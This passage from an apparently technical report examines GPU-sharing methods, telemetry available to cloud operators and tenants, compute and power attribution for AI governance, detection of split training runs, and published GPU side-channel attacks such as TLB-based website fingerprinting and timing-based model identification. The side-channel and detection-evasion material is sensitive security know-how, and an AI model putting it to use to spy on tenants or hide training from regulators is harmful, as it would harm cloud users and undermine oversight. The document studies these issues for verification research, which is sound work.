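which is the same as 1 / (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the throughputs divided by their mean. A value of 0.87 gives c ≈ 0.39. Four tenants with supposedly equal claims on the GPU thus got amounts of work done that differed by nearly 40% of the average, in the standard-deviation sense. Anyone who estimates a tenant's compute from its quota inherits that error.

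Both systems kept tenants out of each other's memory, and an error in one container didn't spread to the others. But these results come from people comparing their own product with a rival, using synthetic workloads on one GPU. Their headline comparison, in which the two systems reach 72% and 85% of ideal MIG performance, is weaker still because VG and PS never ran MIG and instead derived its scores from NVIDIA's specifications and published benchmarks. They also didn't test vGPU, MPS or plain time slicing. The benchmark therefore shows that software limits are approximate but gives no independent evidence that MIG isolates tenants as well as NVIDIA claims.

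### What clouds sell, and what large training runs use

Shared GPUs are an ordinary commercial product. In a paper presented in February 2026, Jin and colleagues list Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr as sellers of virtual machines with vGPUs. These machines usually run on the A10, and a customer commonly gets 4 to 12 gigabytes of the card's memory. Customers typically use them for virtual desktops, cloud gaming and other graphics work. Belkhiri and Dagenais, writing in early 2024, give Google Cloud as an example of passthrough.

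Nobody would choose to train a large model on shared GPUs like these. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes just to store them at 16 bits each, before counting gradients. The GPUs in a training run also have to wait for one another's gradients, so one that loses its turn to another tenant can delay all the rest. In 2021, NVIDIA didn't even support direct transfers between GPUs in MIG mode, over either PCIe or NVLink, its faster link between GPUs. NVIDIA's own example of flexible use is to run seven MIG instances for light inference during the day and merge them into one large instance for training at night.

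Large training runs therefore usually hold whole GPUs, which considerably limits the scope of the problem. Dividing a single GPU matters more for inference, small training jobs and experiments. Even with whole GPUs, tenants on neighboring GPUs may still share the links between those GPUs.

This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, fractions of a GPU are getting bigger. Half of NVIDIA's GB200 has 93 gigabytes of memory, more than a whole standard H100. Second, a verifier would worry about hardware going from inference to training without anyone moving a chip, and the day-and-night example is an innocent version of that change. Reconfiguring MIG normally takes administrator rights, so an honest operator would know about it, but a regulator relying on a dishonest operator might not find out.

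The table below covers two tenants under each arrangement. When time-sliced vGPUs run inside MIG instances, the vGPU row applies to tenants in the same instance and the MIG row applies to tenants in different instances.

| Method | Shared at the same moment | Shared in turn | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | Nothing on the GPU | The whole GPU, from one rental to the next | The whole GPU during the rental |
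| Ordinary time slicing | Memory capacity, power, host link | Compute units, caches, memory bandwidth | Address spaces |
| MPS | Compute units (with optional caps), scheduling hardware, caches, memory capacity and bandwidth, power, clocks, host link | Nothing by design | Address spaces |
| Time-sliced vGPU | Power, host link | Compute units, caches, TLBs, memory bandwidth | Fixed blocks of memory |
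| MIG, between GPU instances | Power, clocks, host link | Nothing while the partition stands | Compute units, crossbar ports, L2 cache banks, memory controllers, DRAM buses and capacity, copy engines |

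## What usage readings remain and why they are hard to divide among tenants

Every reading of a GPU's activity begins in the hardware. A performance counter is a register that counts low-level events, such as the clock cycles in which the tensor cores had work. Sensors on the board measure power and temperature. The GPU's firmware and driver collect these numbers and usually turn the counts into percentages. For example, if the tensor counter rises by 930 million during a second with a billion clock cycles, the tensor cores had work in 93% of the cycles.

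Other programs get the readings through two interfaces. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) supplies a GPU's utilization, memory use, power, temperature and clock speed, and a command-line tool called nvidia-smi prints them. The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) monitors many GPUs at once and adds finer activity counters, including the one for tensor cores.

Under vGPU, the host runs one driver and each virtual machine runs another. The operator queries the host's driver, which has access to the physical GPU. The tenant can query only the driver in its own machine, which reports far fewer readings. Monfared and colleagues write that virtualization "abstracts low-level telemetry", which accurately describes the tenant's position but not the operator's.

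### Who can read what

According to NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, a tenant with a vGPU can read five things: how busy the compute units, memory controller, video encoder and video decoder are, and how much memory is in use. Requests for power, temperature or fan speed return zero, −1 or "not supported", depending on the tool. The tenant also can't read the GPU's serial number and gets a random identifier instead, according to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software Management SDK User Guide* (2026). A tenant would therefore need the operator's help to prove to a regulator which chip it had used.

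The operator still has all the readings for the physical GPU and gets more for each vGPU. It can read the virtual machine's name, its driver version, its memory use and, once a second, its share of the GPU's compute capacity. It can also list the programs running inside the machine. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the host's output names a graphics stress test, FurMark.exe, and shows it using 64% of the GPU's compute capacity and 50% of its memory bandwidth. If the tenant encodes video on Windows, the operator can read the video's format and resolution.

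This information shows a good deal about who is using the GPU and something about what kind of work they are running. A program's name is weak evidence because a tenant can call its training program anything. NVML also has an optional accounting mode, which records each process's start time, how long it was active, its GPU utilization and its peak memory use. In NVIDIA's example, this mode is off for the vGPU.

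NVIDIA's *Profiling* explains that reading the finer counters requires administrator privileges and that some developer tools need the same hardware. An administrator can pause DCGM's collection to run such a tool, but every program on that host that relies on DCGM then gets blank values for these counters until someone resumes collection. Operators may also switch counters off for security. A gap in the record can therefore have an innocent cause, and an operator with something to hide could claim one.

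The table shows who can take each reading on a shared GPU. "Tenant" means a tenant can take the reading for its own work, and a dash means these NVIDIA documents list no such reading.

| Reading | Whole GPU | MIG instance | Virtual machine with a vGPU | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature, clock speed | Operator | – | – | – |
| GPU utilization | Operator | – | Operator, tenant | Operator, tenant |
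| Memory in use | Operator | Operator, tenant | Operator, tenant | Operator, tenant |
| Activity of compute units, tensor cores and memory | Operator | Operator, tenant | Operator, tenant, but only if the vGPU has all of a MIG instance's memory | – |
| Serial number | Operator | – | – | – |

The table omits outside verifiers because they get only the copies of readings that an operator or tenant sends. Monfared and colleagues point out that even an H100 has no built-in sealed log, so nothing in a copy proves that it is unedited.

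Under passthrough, by contrast, the operator can't monitor the GPU from the hypervisor at all, while the tenant's driver has access to the physical GPU, including its power and temperature. The operator still has the rental record and can meter the server's electricity and network traffic. It could ask the tenant to run a monitoring program, but the tenant administers the virtual machine and could stop or alter that program. Large training runs, which a regulator cares about most, usually hold whole GPUs. In a virtualized cloud, the operator would therefore often know exactly who the customer is for these runs but have the fewest readings from inside the chip.

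MIG is more favorable to the operator, except when several vGPUs share an instance. For a vGPU on a MIG instance, nvidia-smi prints "N/A" instead of the usual utilization figure, but the operator can read a dozen or more activity counters once a second. A tenant running Linux can read them for its own vGPU. NVIDIA supports these counters only when the vGPU has all of the instance's memory. On GPUs where several vGPUs time-share one instance, the operator can apparently see each tenant's memory use but not its activity.

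Even when the operator and the tenant can both read a vGPU's utilization, they may get different figures for the same work. The hypervisor shows utilization as a percentage of the physical GPU, while the virtual machine shows it as a percentage of the most that the vGPU may use. If a tenant has a fixed quarter of the GPU and uses all of that quarter, the operator reads 25% and the tenant reads 100%. (NVIDIA's guide attributes this case to the equal-share scheduler, but the description fits fixed share.) A verifier who mistook the tenant's figure for a share of the whole GPU would overestimate the tenant's use fourfold.

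With MIG, the denominator is even less clear. NVIDIA also describes the MIG activity counters as percentages of the physical GPU, but its example shows one vGPU with its compute units 97% active. It is hard to see how part of a chip could reach 97% if the denominator were the whole chip.

### What "GPU utilization" measures

GPU utilization, the most common reading, is easily misunderstood. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of a sample period, between a sixth of a second and one second long, during which at least one kernel of any size was running. An H100 has 132 compute units, so a kernel that keeps one of them busy for the whole period gives a reading of 100% while using less than 1% of the units.

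NVML's memory utilization figure works the same way. It is the percentage of time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory, however slowly. Alibaba Cloud's *Introduction to metrics* says that one of its readings shows whether a GPU is occupied, not how intensively it is being used. But it describes memory utilization as a share of maximum bandwidth, so 450 gigabytes per second on a GPU capable of 900 would read as 50%. Because NVML measures a share of time instead, two people comparing "memory utilization" across providers might be comparing different quantities.

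DCGM's counters are more informative. Its compute-unit activity is the fraction of time in which a unit had at least one batch of threads on it, averaged over all the units. The result is 20% whether a kernel occupies a fifth of the units for the whole interval or every unit for a fifth of the interval. Threads waiting for data count as active, which is why NVIDIA calls a value of 80% necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the GPU. Tensor activity, the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores were working, is more relevant to AI.

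These invented cases show how far apart the three readings can be on an H100.

| What the GPU does throughout the interval | GPU utilization | Compute-unit activity | Tensor activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit runs ordinary arithmetic | 100% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Every unit has threads waiting for data | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Every unit multiplies matrices for a fifth of the time, then stops | 20% | 20% | At most 20% |

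An auditor with only the first column would rank the third GPU as the least busy, although it may be the only one doing much AI work. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in real jobs on Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California. Jobs that used only the tensor cores had a mean GPU utilization of 20%, while jobs that used only the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which is common in physical simulation, averaged 36%. Across all the jobs, however, utilization had a rank correlation of 0.76 with compute-unit activity, so it is still a fair guide to which jobs are generally busier.

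Software faults can also produce misleading readings. NVIDIA's known issues for vGPU have included idle A100, A40 and A10 GPUs that showed 100% utilization, and accounting records that wrongly listed a process's peak memory use as zero. Anyone using these readings to accuse a customer would first have to rule out such faults.

### Matching readings to jobs

A reading from a physical GPU includes the time and the GPU's identity, but usually not the customer's. The Perlmutter study illustrates how an operator identifies the customer, and why the method fails when tenants share a GPU.

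Perlmutter has 1,792 GPU nodes, or servers, each with four A100s. Its administrators recorded DCGM counters every 10 seconds from March 1 to April 1, 2025. Each record had a time, a node number and a GPU number but no job number. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to nodes, kept a separate list of when each job started and ended and which nodes it used. Cankur and colleagues matched each reading to the job running on that node at that time. After removing staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs with mean utilization below 1%, they had readings for 75,703 jobs.

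The match is unambiguous because the scheduler gives each job whole nodes. If four vGPU tenants had shared one GPU, the same lookup would have returned four names for every reading. Sampling the GPU more often wouldn't help much. DCGM samples once a second by default and at most ten times a second, while a vGPU tenant's turn lasts about 2 milliseconds, so even the fastest sample covers dozens of turns. Faster sampling can also make the readings less accurate. Some counters can't run at the same time, so DCGM alternates between them, and at high sampling rates it returns zeros for counters it hasn't reached yet.

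Exclusive nodes also make compute use harder to account for. Among the jobs with four GPUs, 12% never used three of them, so an estimate of their computation based on the allocation alone would be at least four times the true figure. Memory allocations also lead to overestimates. Of the jobs that explicitly asked for 80-gigabyte GPUs, 55% never used more than half of that memory.

### Dividing activity between tenants who take turns

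The operator of a time-sliced GPU can read how much time each virtual machine used, but the documented readings for each virtual machine don't include tensor activity. Suppose tenants A and B each use an H100 for half of the time, and the tensor cores are active for 40% of the time overall. A could be training a model and account for all of that 40% while B renders images, or the reverse, or the tensor activity could be split between them. The operator knows exactly how long each tenant used the GPU but can't tell whether A did most of the AI computation or none of it.

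There is a way out if the shares vary. Let *a* be the tensor activity while A has the GPU and *b* the activity while B has it. Suppose that in one interval A has 80% of the time and B 20%, and tensor activity is 44%. In another, A has 30% and B 70%, and it is 19%. Then

0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.44

0.3*a* + 0.7*b* = 0.19

The solution is *a* = 0.54 and *b* = 0.04, so A is doing nearly all the matrix multiplication. With real data the operator would fit the two numbers to thousands of intervals, which would average out some of the noise.

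The method assumes that each tenant behaves roughly the same way from one interval to the next, and it requires the tenants' shares to change. If both tenants are always busy under a fixed-share scheduler, every interval gives the same equation and the operator learns nothing more. Fixed-share scheduling therefore makes time easiest to account for, but it can make the kind of work harder to identify. The problem doesn't arise between tenants in separate MIG instances, because each instance has its own activity counters.

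### Dividing power

Power is hard to divide among tenants under every kind of sharing because the sensor measures the whole board. It is also hard to divide in principle, because two tenants running together rarely draw exactly the sum of what each would draw alone.

A hypothetical GPU draws 100 watts when idle, 300 when tenant A works alone, 250 when tenant B works alone, and 380 when both work. A alone adds 200 watts to the idle level and B alone adds 150, but together they add only 280. The 70-watt difference could reflect circuits that either tenant would have switched on alone, or a clock that slowed down to keep the board within its power limit. The four measurements don't determine how to divide this reduction between the tenants.

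| Rule | A's share | B's share | Difference from 280 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each tenant what it would draw alone | 200 W | 150 W | 70 W too much |
| Charge each tenant what it adds to the other (marginal) | 130 W | 80 W | 70 W unassigned |
| Shapley rule | 165 W | 115 W | None |

The Shapley rule, from cooperative game theory, gives each tenant the average of what it adds across every possible order of arrival. A adds 200 watts if it arrives first and 130 if it arrives after B, so its share is 165 watts. B adds 150 watts if it arrives first and 80 if it arrives after A, so its share is 115. The rule's main attraction is that the shares always add up to the total. Tenants who contribute equally also get equal shares.

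A split that is fair in this sense does not show how much power each tenant physically used. Even with no measurement error, A's share is 27% higher under the Shapley rule than under marginal charging. If a verifier estimated a tenant's computation from its assigned watts, the estimate would also depend on which rule was used.

The Shapley rule also requires the power draw of every combination of tenants. Besides the idle level, that means three measurements for two tenants and 127 for the seven tenants that one MIG GPU can hold. An operator can hardly ask paying customers to pause their work for all of these measurements, and the workloads would change before they were finished.

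A more practical approach is for the operator to run its own test programs one at a time, record activity and power, and fit a formula that predicts power from the activity counters. The operator then applies the formula to each MIG instance and scales the predictions to match the board's total. If the formula gave 190 watts for A and 140 for B in the example, scaling to 280 would leave them with about 161 and 119. These are close to the Shapley shares only because the predictions invented for the example were good. The real error depends on how closely the test programs resemble the customers' work. The operator can't check the division directly, because no sensor measures a single instance.

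Measurements from unshared GPUs suggest how such a formula could go wrong. Cankur and colleagues classed about 80% of jobs on Perlmutter as memory-bound, meaning that memory speed limited them more than arithmetic speed. These jobs tended to use more energy than compute-bound jobs with similar GPU-hours. A formula based mainly on compute-unit activity would then assign too little of the power to memory-heavy tenants. Anyone who inferred computation from power would overestimate how much those tenants computed.

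Idle power isn't constant either. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded power and activity every second for 31 days on 756 GPUs at a university. They looked for periods of at least five seconds when a program was loaded but did almost nothing, with every activity counter below 5% and data traffic below a gigabyte per second. In their example, an L40S drew about 110 watts in this state and about 35 watts after the program ended.

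In jobs lasting at least two hours, these periods took up 15% of assigned GPU time and 10% of the energy. They were especially common in inference, where a model stays loaded between bursts of requests. A tenant can therefore draw considerable power while its utilization reads close to zero.

This creates a second division problem on a shared GPU. Suppose both tenants have programs loaded on a GPU like that L40S, but neither is running any work. Unloading one tenant's programs would not reduce the extra 75 watts, so marginal charging assigns none of it to either tenant. The Shapley rule assigns each 37.5 watts. If the operator treats 110 watts as the idle level, it leaves the 75 watts out of the division, and a tenant that keeps a model loaded all day without using it appears to consume no power.

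Lei and colleagues didn't have to divide a GPU's power among jobs because their cluster gives each job whole GPUs. They still couldn't divide it among the arithmetic, memory and communication circuits, because NVIDIA doesn't provide that breakdown consistently across GPU generations. Measuring power was still useful, since the GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at their rated power for the whole month. An estimate from rated power and hours would have been 2.4 times the measured total.

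### How much computation, and with what error

With an activity reading, the operator can put a measured fraction of peak speed into the compute-accounting formula in place of an assumed utilization. Cankur and colleagues do this for every sample, multiplying the A100's rated speed by the activity of the relevant circuits. Adding up the samples over a job gives its total. For an H100 with 40% tensor activity over 30 days, the formula gives

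10^15 × 0.40 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^21 operations

Errors in the three terms multiply. Time is usually the most reliable term because the operator bills for it, while the other two are less certain than they look.

An example in NVIDIA's documentation can be used to test the formula. A program fills an A100 with 16-bit matrix multiplications and reports its own speed, about 253 trillion operations per second, while DCGM shows tensor activity of 93%. The A100's rated peak for this kind of arithmetic is 312 trillion, so the formula gives 290 trillion, about 15% too high. The most likely explanation is a reduced clock speed. The rated peak assumes that the chip runs at its highest speed, but a GPU under heavy load often slows down to limit its power. The activity counter measures the fraction of cycles in use, not the number of cycles per second. An operator can correct for this by also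 recording the clock speed. This is only one test on one chip, but the workload is simple and favorable, and most real workloads are messier.

Choosing the wrong peak rate can introduce a much larger error. An H100's rated speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, and DCGM's general tensor counter combines several number formats, so an estimate made without knowing which format the customer used may be off by a factor of two. The counters for MIG-backed vGPUs help somewhat because they separate half-precision from integer multiplication.

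If the peak rate is 15% too high, the activity fraction 10% too high, and the time 1% too high, the estimate is 1.15 × 1.10 × 1.01 ≈ 1.28 times the true figure. Random errors mostly cancel out over many GPUs. If each GPU's reading is off by 10% in an unpredictable direction, the total for 1,000 GPUs is off by only about 0.3%. Averaging does not remove the error from a wrong clock speed or number format, because it affects every GPU in the same direction.

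This favors large customers on whole GPUs, whose total computation an honest operator could probably estimate to within a few tens of percent. That is accurate enough to tell a run of 10^26 operations from one of 10^25, but not to settle whether a run reached 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26. For a tenant on a time-sliced GPU, it is also uncertain who used the tensor cores. In the example with 40% tensor activity, A's computation for the month could be anywhere between zero and 10^21 operations.

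### Linking work spread over accounts and providers

Even if an operator has a good estimate for every job, a customer can spread one training run over many jobs. The operator only has to add up the estimates if the jobs all belong to one account, but if the customer uses several accounts or providers, someone has to discover that the jobs belong together.

Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that this is manageable. The paper builds on proposals in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist co-wrote. They call such splitting "structuring", the financial term for how money launderers split up their transfers. In the sequential version, a developer partly trains a model on one account, then moves the weights to another account to continue training. In the parallel version, several accounts train at once and exchange updates. A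 developer can also disguise a job, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training resembles inference.

They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs. They also assume that these providers can record each job's computation, network traffic and similar quantities, know who their customers are, and share reports on large jobs with one another or with a central body, under coded customer names if necessary. Finally, they assume that developers want to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

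The first step sorts individual jobs by comparing each one with thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and data rate between servers. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it as training. A job that exceeds only one or two counts as potentially training. The sorting can be crude because a suspicious job only leads to an inspection. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the total-operations threshold at 10^24 so that the procedure can pick up parts of a larger run.

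The second step combines one customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If a combination exceeds the legal limit on operations, or a limit on speed, someone inspects the customer. The speed limit is low enough that a developer who stayed under it would need three or four years to reach 10^26 operations.

A customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the arithmetic that training requires. Detection based on the total amount of arithmetic therefore doesn't depend on recognizing a subtle pattern, whereas classifiers built on GPU readings do. Splitting a run into parts done at different times doesn't reduce the total either, provided that all the parts are recorded under the same customer's name.

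This approach could produce many false alarms at the paper's thresholds. The four-year speed limit, 10^26 operations averaged over four years, is about 8 × 10^17 operations per second, the rated speed of roughly 800 H100s. If the company from earlier that rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days uses H100s, their rated capacity over the month is 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The company exceeds both the first threshold and the speed limit, so it faces an inspection even if it only runs a chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, but far more can afford 1,000 GPUs for a month.

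The problem would grow over time. The paper cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If regulators lowered the legal limit at that rate, it would fall from 10^26 to below 4 × 10^24 after three years, and the lower thresholds would fall with it.

A more serious weakness is that the second step begins with a customer's identity. If two shell companies hold the two accounts in a sequential run, the procedure treats them as separate customers and never adds their jobs together. The transfer of weights from one account to the other might reveal the connection, but the procedure checks for data exchange only between jobs that run at the same time. Linking the accounts then depends on whether the providers' identity checks reveal the common owner. That owner has to be identified from company registers and payment records,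 because the readings can establish only how much each account did.

Parallel runs leave better technical evidence, because the accounts have to exchange updates. For a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, one update is about 140 gigabytes. If a run involved 100,000 updates, each account would send about 14 petabytes. Researchers have cut this traffic about 500-fold by exchanging updates less often, which would reduce it to 28 terabytes. Seferis and Fist argue that this amount would still stand out, since a training job normally sends nothing to the outside world, and that the exchanges would come at regular intervals. They also note that the experiments behind the 500-fold reduction used only four servers with eight GPUs each and models of up to a billion weights. It is less clear whether the traffic would stand out in an account that also serves millions of users.

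The paper acknowledges that the procedure fails in one case, when training needs almost no exchange of data. For example, a developer might train parts of a model independently and join them at the end. Small parts are even harder to detect, because jobs that stay under all three thresholds in the first step never reach the second. The providers would then have no reason to compare these jobs, however accurate the readings for each one were. The procedure would also miss someone who strips the safety training out of a published model, because this takes too little computation for any threshold of this kind to apply.

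Seferis and Fist argue for all of this but didn't test the procedure on providers' records. They acknowledge that the public cloud workload datasets that could be used for a test don't resemble the largest training runs. The phrase "likely feasible" in their title seems about right for a group of honest providers watching a customer who uses its own name, but it is too optimistic for a customer with several convincing names or a provider that leaves jobs out of its reports.

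## Timing leakage between tenants on one GPU

A tenant on a shared GPU can't read the operator's counters, but it can time its own work. When a read or a small program takes longer than usual, another tenant's activity may have caused the delay. In three papers from 2026, such delays revealed surprisingly well what a neighbor was doing, but not who it was. The operator of a time-sliced GPU often can't tell from its own readings what a tenant is doing.

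### Contention and surviving state

Contention occurs when two tenants need the same part of the machine at the same time. For example, if both send data over the link between the GPU and its host, each transfer slows down until the other finishes. A tenant can observe a neighbor through contention only while both are running.

After one tenant stops running, a cache or translation lookaside buffer (TLB) still holds its entries when the next tenant's turn begins. The next tenant can detect that these entries displaced its own by timing its own reads.

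Jin and colleagues point out that time slicing under vGPU rules out most contention because tenants take turns. But tenants share the same caches and TLBs, and the vGPU software doesn't clear the TLBs between turns.

MIG has roughly the opposite effect. Tenants can compete for anything the partition leaves undivided, such as the host link, but they can't displace each other's entries in the L2 cache. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) confirmed this cache isolation on an H100, then found a different way for activity to cross the partition.

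### Translation buffers across vGPU turns

Jin and colleagues looked for surviving state on an A10. The data cache was a poor candidate because a neighbor with the GPU to itself for a few milliseconds can overwrite most of it whatever its workload, so an observer would see much the same result every time. Each TLB entry, by contrast, covers a wide range of addresses. With the page size that CUDA programs normally use, the A10's largest TLB can cover 64 gigabytes, while the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory. A neighbor is therefore much less likely to replace every entry, and which entries it does replace depends on its workload.

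In principle, the observer fills the TLB with its own entries during one turn, lets the neighbor run, and then times its own reads in its next turn. The A10's largest TLB has 256 groups of eight entries, and the observer can estimate from the timing how many of the eight the neighbor displaced in each group. The count matters because a graphics program touches most of the groups in every turn, so knowing only whether each group was touched would reveal very little.

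Each round of measurement gives 256 numbers between 0 and 8. Five hundred rounds take about 1.5 seconds, so the observer gets more than 300 snapshots a second. The operator's reading of a virtual machine's utilization updates only once a second. The patterns are also similar from run to run, partly because a program on a vGPU uses the same virtual addresses each time.

To test what the patterns reveal, Jin and colleagues gave two virtual machines 8 gigabytes each of one A10. One machine opened web pages in the Edge browser, which uses the GPU to draw them, while the other recorded traces of 1,000 rounds. They trained a classifier on traces of 100 websites from a practice machine, then tested it on 20 visits to each site from a different machine. The classifier named the right site 91% of the time on average, compared with 1% for guessing. It was right on all 20 visits for 44 of the sites,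 but on only 45% of visits for the worst two. It tended to confuse sites with similar pages, such as outlook.com and live.com.

The observer only needed to share the GPU, whereas earlier attacks of this kind generally needed a malicious program on the victim's own machine. But every page in the test was on the classifier's list, and such a classifier returns the closest match even when the true page isn't on the list. The 91% is therefore an upper estimate of how well the method would work on ordinary browsing.

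The second test used *Counter-Strike 2*, a shooting game in which players often hide to ambush opponents. The observer could easily tell whether the neighbor's character was moving, because a changing scene gives the GPU much more to draw. To find where the character was hiding, the observer, who was also playing, stayed behind a wall and walked in and out of the area that a player at a suspected hiding place would be facing. The game doesn't draw a character behind a wall, but it apparently still does a little work to check whether the wall blocks the view. After five seconds of measurement in each position, the change in the TLB pattern was at least five times as large at the right hiding place as at any wrong one. Jin and colleagues tested four maps with six candidate places on each, so the result rests on only four correct identifications.

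Neither test involved AI. A training job may well leave a distinctive TLB pattern too, but Jin and colleagues report no accuracy figure for it. Other tenants would add noise, though the researchers expect little of it in practice because providers put few customers on each expensive GPU and customers tend to release their machines as soon as they finish. They recorded traces on Azure and Alibaba Cloud to support this, but ran the website and game tests on their own server.

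The time an observer waits between its turns also gives evidence of the operator's scheduling policy. On the researchers' server, the waits varied noticeably under best-effort scheduling and hardly at all under the two stricter policies. Waits on Azure and Vultr varied a lot, so Jin and colleagues concluded that both clouds use best effort. A customer can thus check an operator's claim about its scheduling policy without access to the host, which is useful for compute accounting because the policy determines each tenant's upper limit.

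NVIDIA first asked the researchers to keep the finding confidential. It lifted that restriction on March 21, 2025, after deciding that the issue wasn't a bug, and said that newer GPU designs would separate tenants' TLB entries better.

### The length of a neighbor's turn

With time slicing, an observer can learn about a neighbor from the length of its turn alone, without using a cache or a TLB. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, found that the three desktop GPUs they tested end a program's turn after about 2 milliseconds if another program is waiting. A program with less to do gives up the GPU earlier. If an observer can measure how long it was off the GPU, it knows approximately how much work the neighbor had.

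The observer measures a neighbor's activity with a small program that uses almost no memory and runs slightly longer than one turn on the GPU. If the program takes 2.5 milliseconds on an idle GPU and 3.2 milliseconds next to a neighbor, about 0.2 of the extra 0.7 milliseconds is measurement overhead, so the neighbor's turn lasted about half a millisecond. Thousands of such measurements in a row show when the neighbor was busy and for how long.

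This is arguably contention in which the tenants compete for the GPU's time. It differs from other kinds because separating the tenants' caches or hiding the performance counters wouldn't stop it.

Kim and colleagues used the method to identify which of 20 image-recognition models a neighbor was training. They measure success with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the classifier's answers for a model that are correct, and recall is the share of that model's real runs that the classifier finds. The score is

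F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

so it is high only if both rates are high. Across the three GPUs the average was 94.4%, against about 5% for guessing. The choice of training images hardly mattered. The score was 94.8% when the neighbor trained on images that the researchers had also used to prepare the classifier, and 94.0% when it trained on different ones. The timing pattern therefore comes mainly from the structure of the model.

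Of the three attacks, this one comes closest to detecting covert repurposing, because it observes training directly. But every test run was a training run, and the classifier only had to identify which of 20 models was being trained, so the paper gives no direct evidence of how well it could tell training from inference. That might be easier than telling a 13-layer network from a 16-layer one, since training repeats the same steps for hours, or harder, since inference comes in many more varieties than the test included.

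Kim and colleagues also identified visits to 200 websites in Chrome, with an average accuracy of about 93%. Turning on Multi-Process Service didn't prevent this. It covers only CUDA programs, so the browser's graphics work still alternated with the observer's program on the GPU.

Other programs running on the GPU make the method much less reliable. On one of the GPUs, Kim and colleagues repeated the test of the 20 models with one to three background programs running.

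| Background programs | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Same number when preparing the classifier and when using it | 85.9% |
| Different numbers | 67.7% |
| Worst case (one program, then three) | 50.2% |

They suggest that an observer could read the background load from nvidia-smi and choose a suitable classifier. This is possible on a single host where all the programs use the same driver. A vGPU tenant sees only its own programs in nvidia-smi, so it would have to guess the load.

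Kim and colleagues ran their experiments between programs on one operating system and didn't test virtual machines. Jin and colleagues found that a vGPU tenant's waits vary with its neighbors' load under best effort, so the turn lengths probably leak between virtual machines too. They found nearly constant waits under equal share and fixed share, which would leave an observer with almost nothing to measure. Fixed share also made it hard for the operator to separate two tenants' tensor activity, and it would apparently hide the tenants' work from each other too.

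NVIDIA acknowledged the finding but told the researchers that such threats are hard to eliminate entirely without a significant loss of performance. For highly sensitive work, it recommended features such as MIG and confidential computing, which encrypts and isolates a workload, to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU. Kim and colleagues agree that MIG would block their method, because tenants in different instances don't wait for each other's turns.

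### What earlier studies found under MIG

Researchers had found gaps in MIG's separation before 2026. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), by Zhang, Allen and colleagues, showed that the A100 generation divided the caches and memory among instances but not one level of the TLB. Two instances could therefore displace each other's TLB entries, although neither could access the other's data. This is an unusual case of state surviving between tenants who run at the same time. According to Gu and colleagues, an observer could use this leak to identify a neighbor's image-recognition model, but only while the neighbor was loading the model. They add that NVIDIA says it has mitigated the leak on the H100 generation.

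The following year, *Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, examined the parts of a GPU outside its compute units and caches. One channel it describes uses the GPU's memory clock, which slows down when the GPU is idle to save power. On a desktop RTX 3080, the memory ran at 405 megahertz when idle. It jumped to 9,251 megahertz as soon as any program launched a kernel, even an empty one, and stayed there for a while after the kernel ended. Any program could read the clock speed through NVML without administrator rights, so a sender could pass a message by keeping the clock high for longer or shorter periods. The channel was slow because the researchers spaced the kernels half a second to four seconds apart, and the periods were easiest to distinguish at the longest spacing.

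Miao and colleagues measured the clock result under Multi-Process Service, on a card that doesn't support MIG, though later accounts could easily mistake it for a leak through MIG. Between MIG instances, they found contention on the host link, whose capacity the instances share dynamically. If one tenant transfers a lot of data, another tenant's transfers slow down. They reported their findings to NVIDIA in February 2024, and NVIDIA acknowledged receipt.

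Traffic on the host link might help with attribution by distinguishing training from inference. Gu and colleagues note that training moves a substantial amount of data over the link, while inference hardly uses it if the whole model fits in the GPU's memory. A busy link would still be only weak evidence of training, because inference with a model too large for the GPU's memory also keeps the link busy, as do other devices attached to the host. A tenant with a small dataset could presumably also copy it to the GPU once and then train with almost no traffic on the link.

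### Memory barriers across MIG instances

A GPU can reorder a program's memory reads and writes. When the order matters, the program uses a memory barrier, an instruction that makes certain operations take effect before others can proceed. Gu and colleagues found that a barrier in one MIG instance has side effects in the others.

They noticed this by running a program that did almost nothing in one instance of an H100 and counting its requests to the L2 cache. The count rose when a second instance launched a kernel or performed some operations that copy or release memory, although the first program hadn't changed. Ordinary reads and writes in the second instance had no such effect. Kernel launches and those memory operations cause the GPU to issue barriers automatically, and the barriers evidently reach the whole L2 cache instead of only the second instance's part.

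Normally, only an administrator can use the counter that revealed this, so the researchers looked for a delay that any tenant could measure. One kind of read takes about 0.7% longer while another instance is launching kernels, which adds about 11 clock cycles to a read of roughly 1,570. The delay is stable enough to show up clearly when the observer issues many such reads at once.

Gu and colleagues first measured how fast two cooperating tenants could pass messages this way. The usual measure is channel capacity, which discounts the raw speed for errors:

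capacity = raw rate × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

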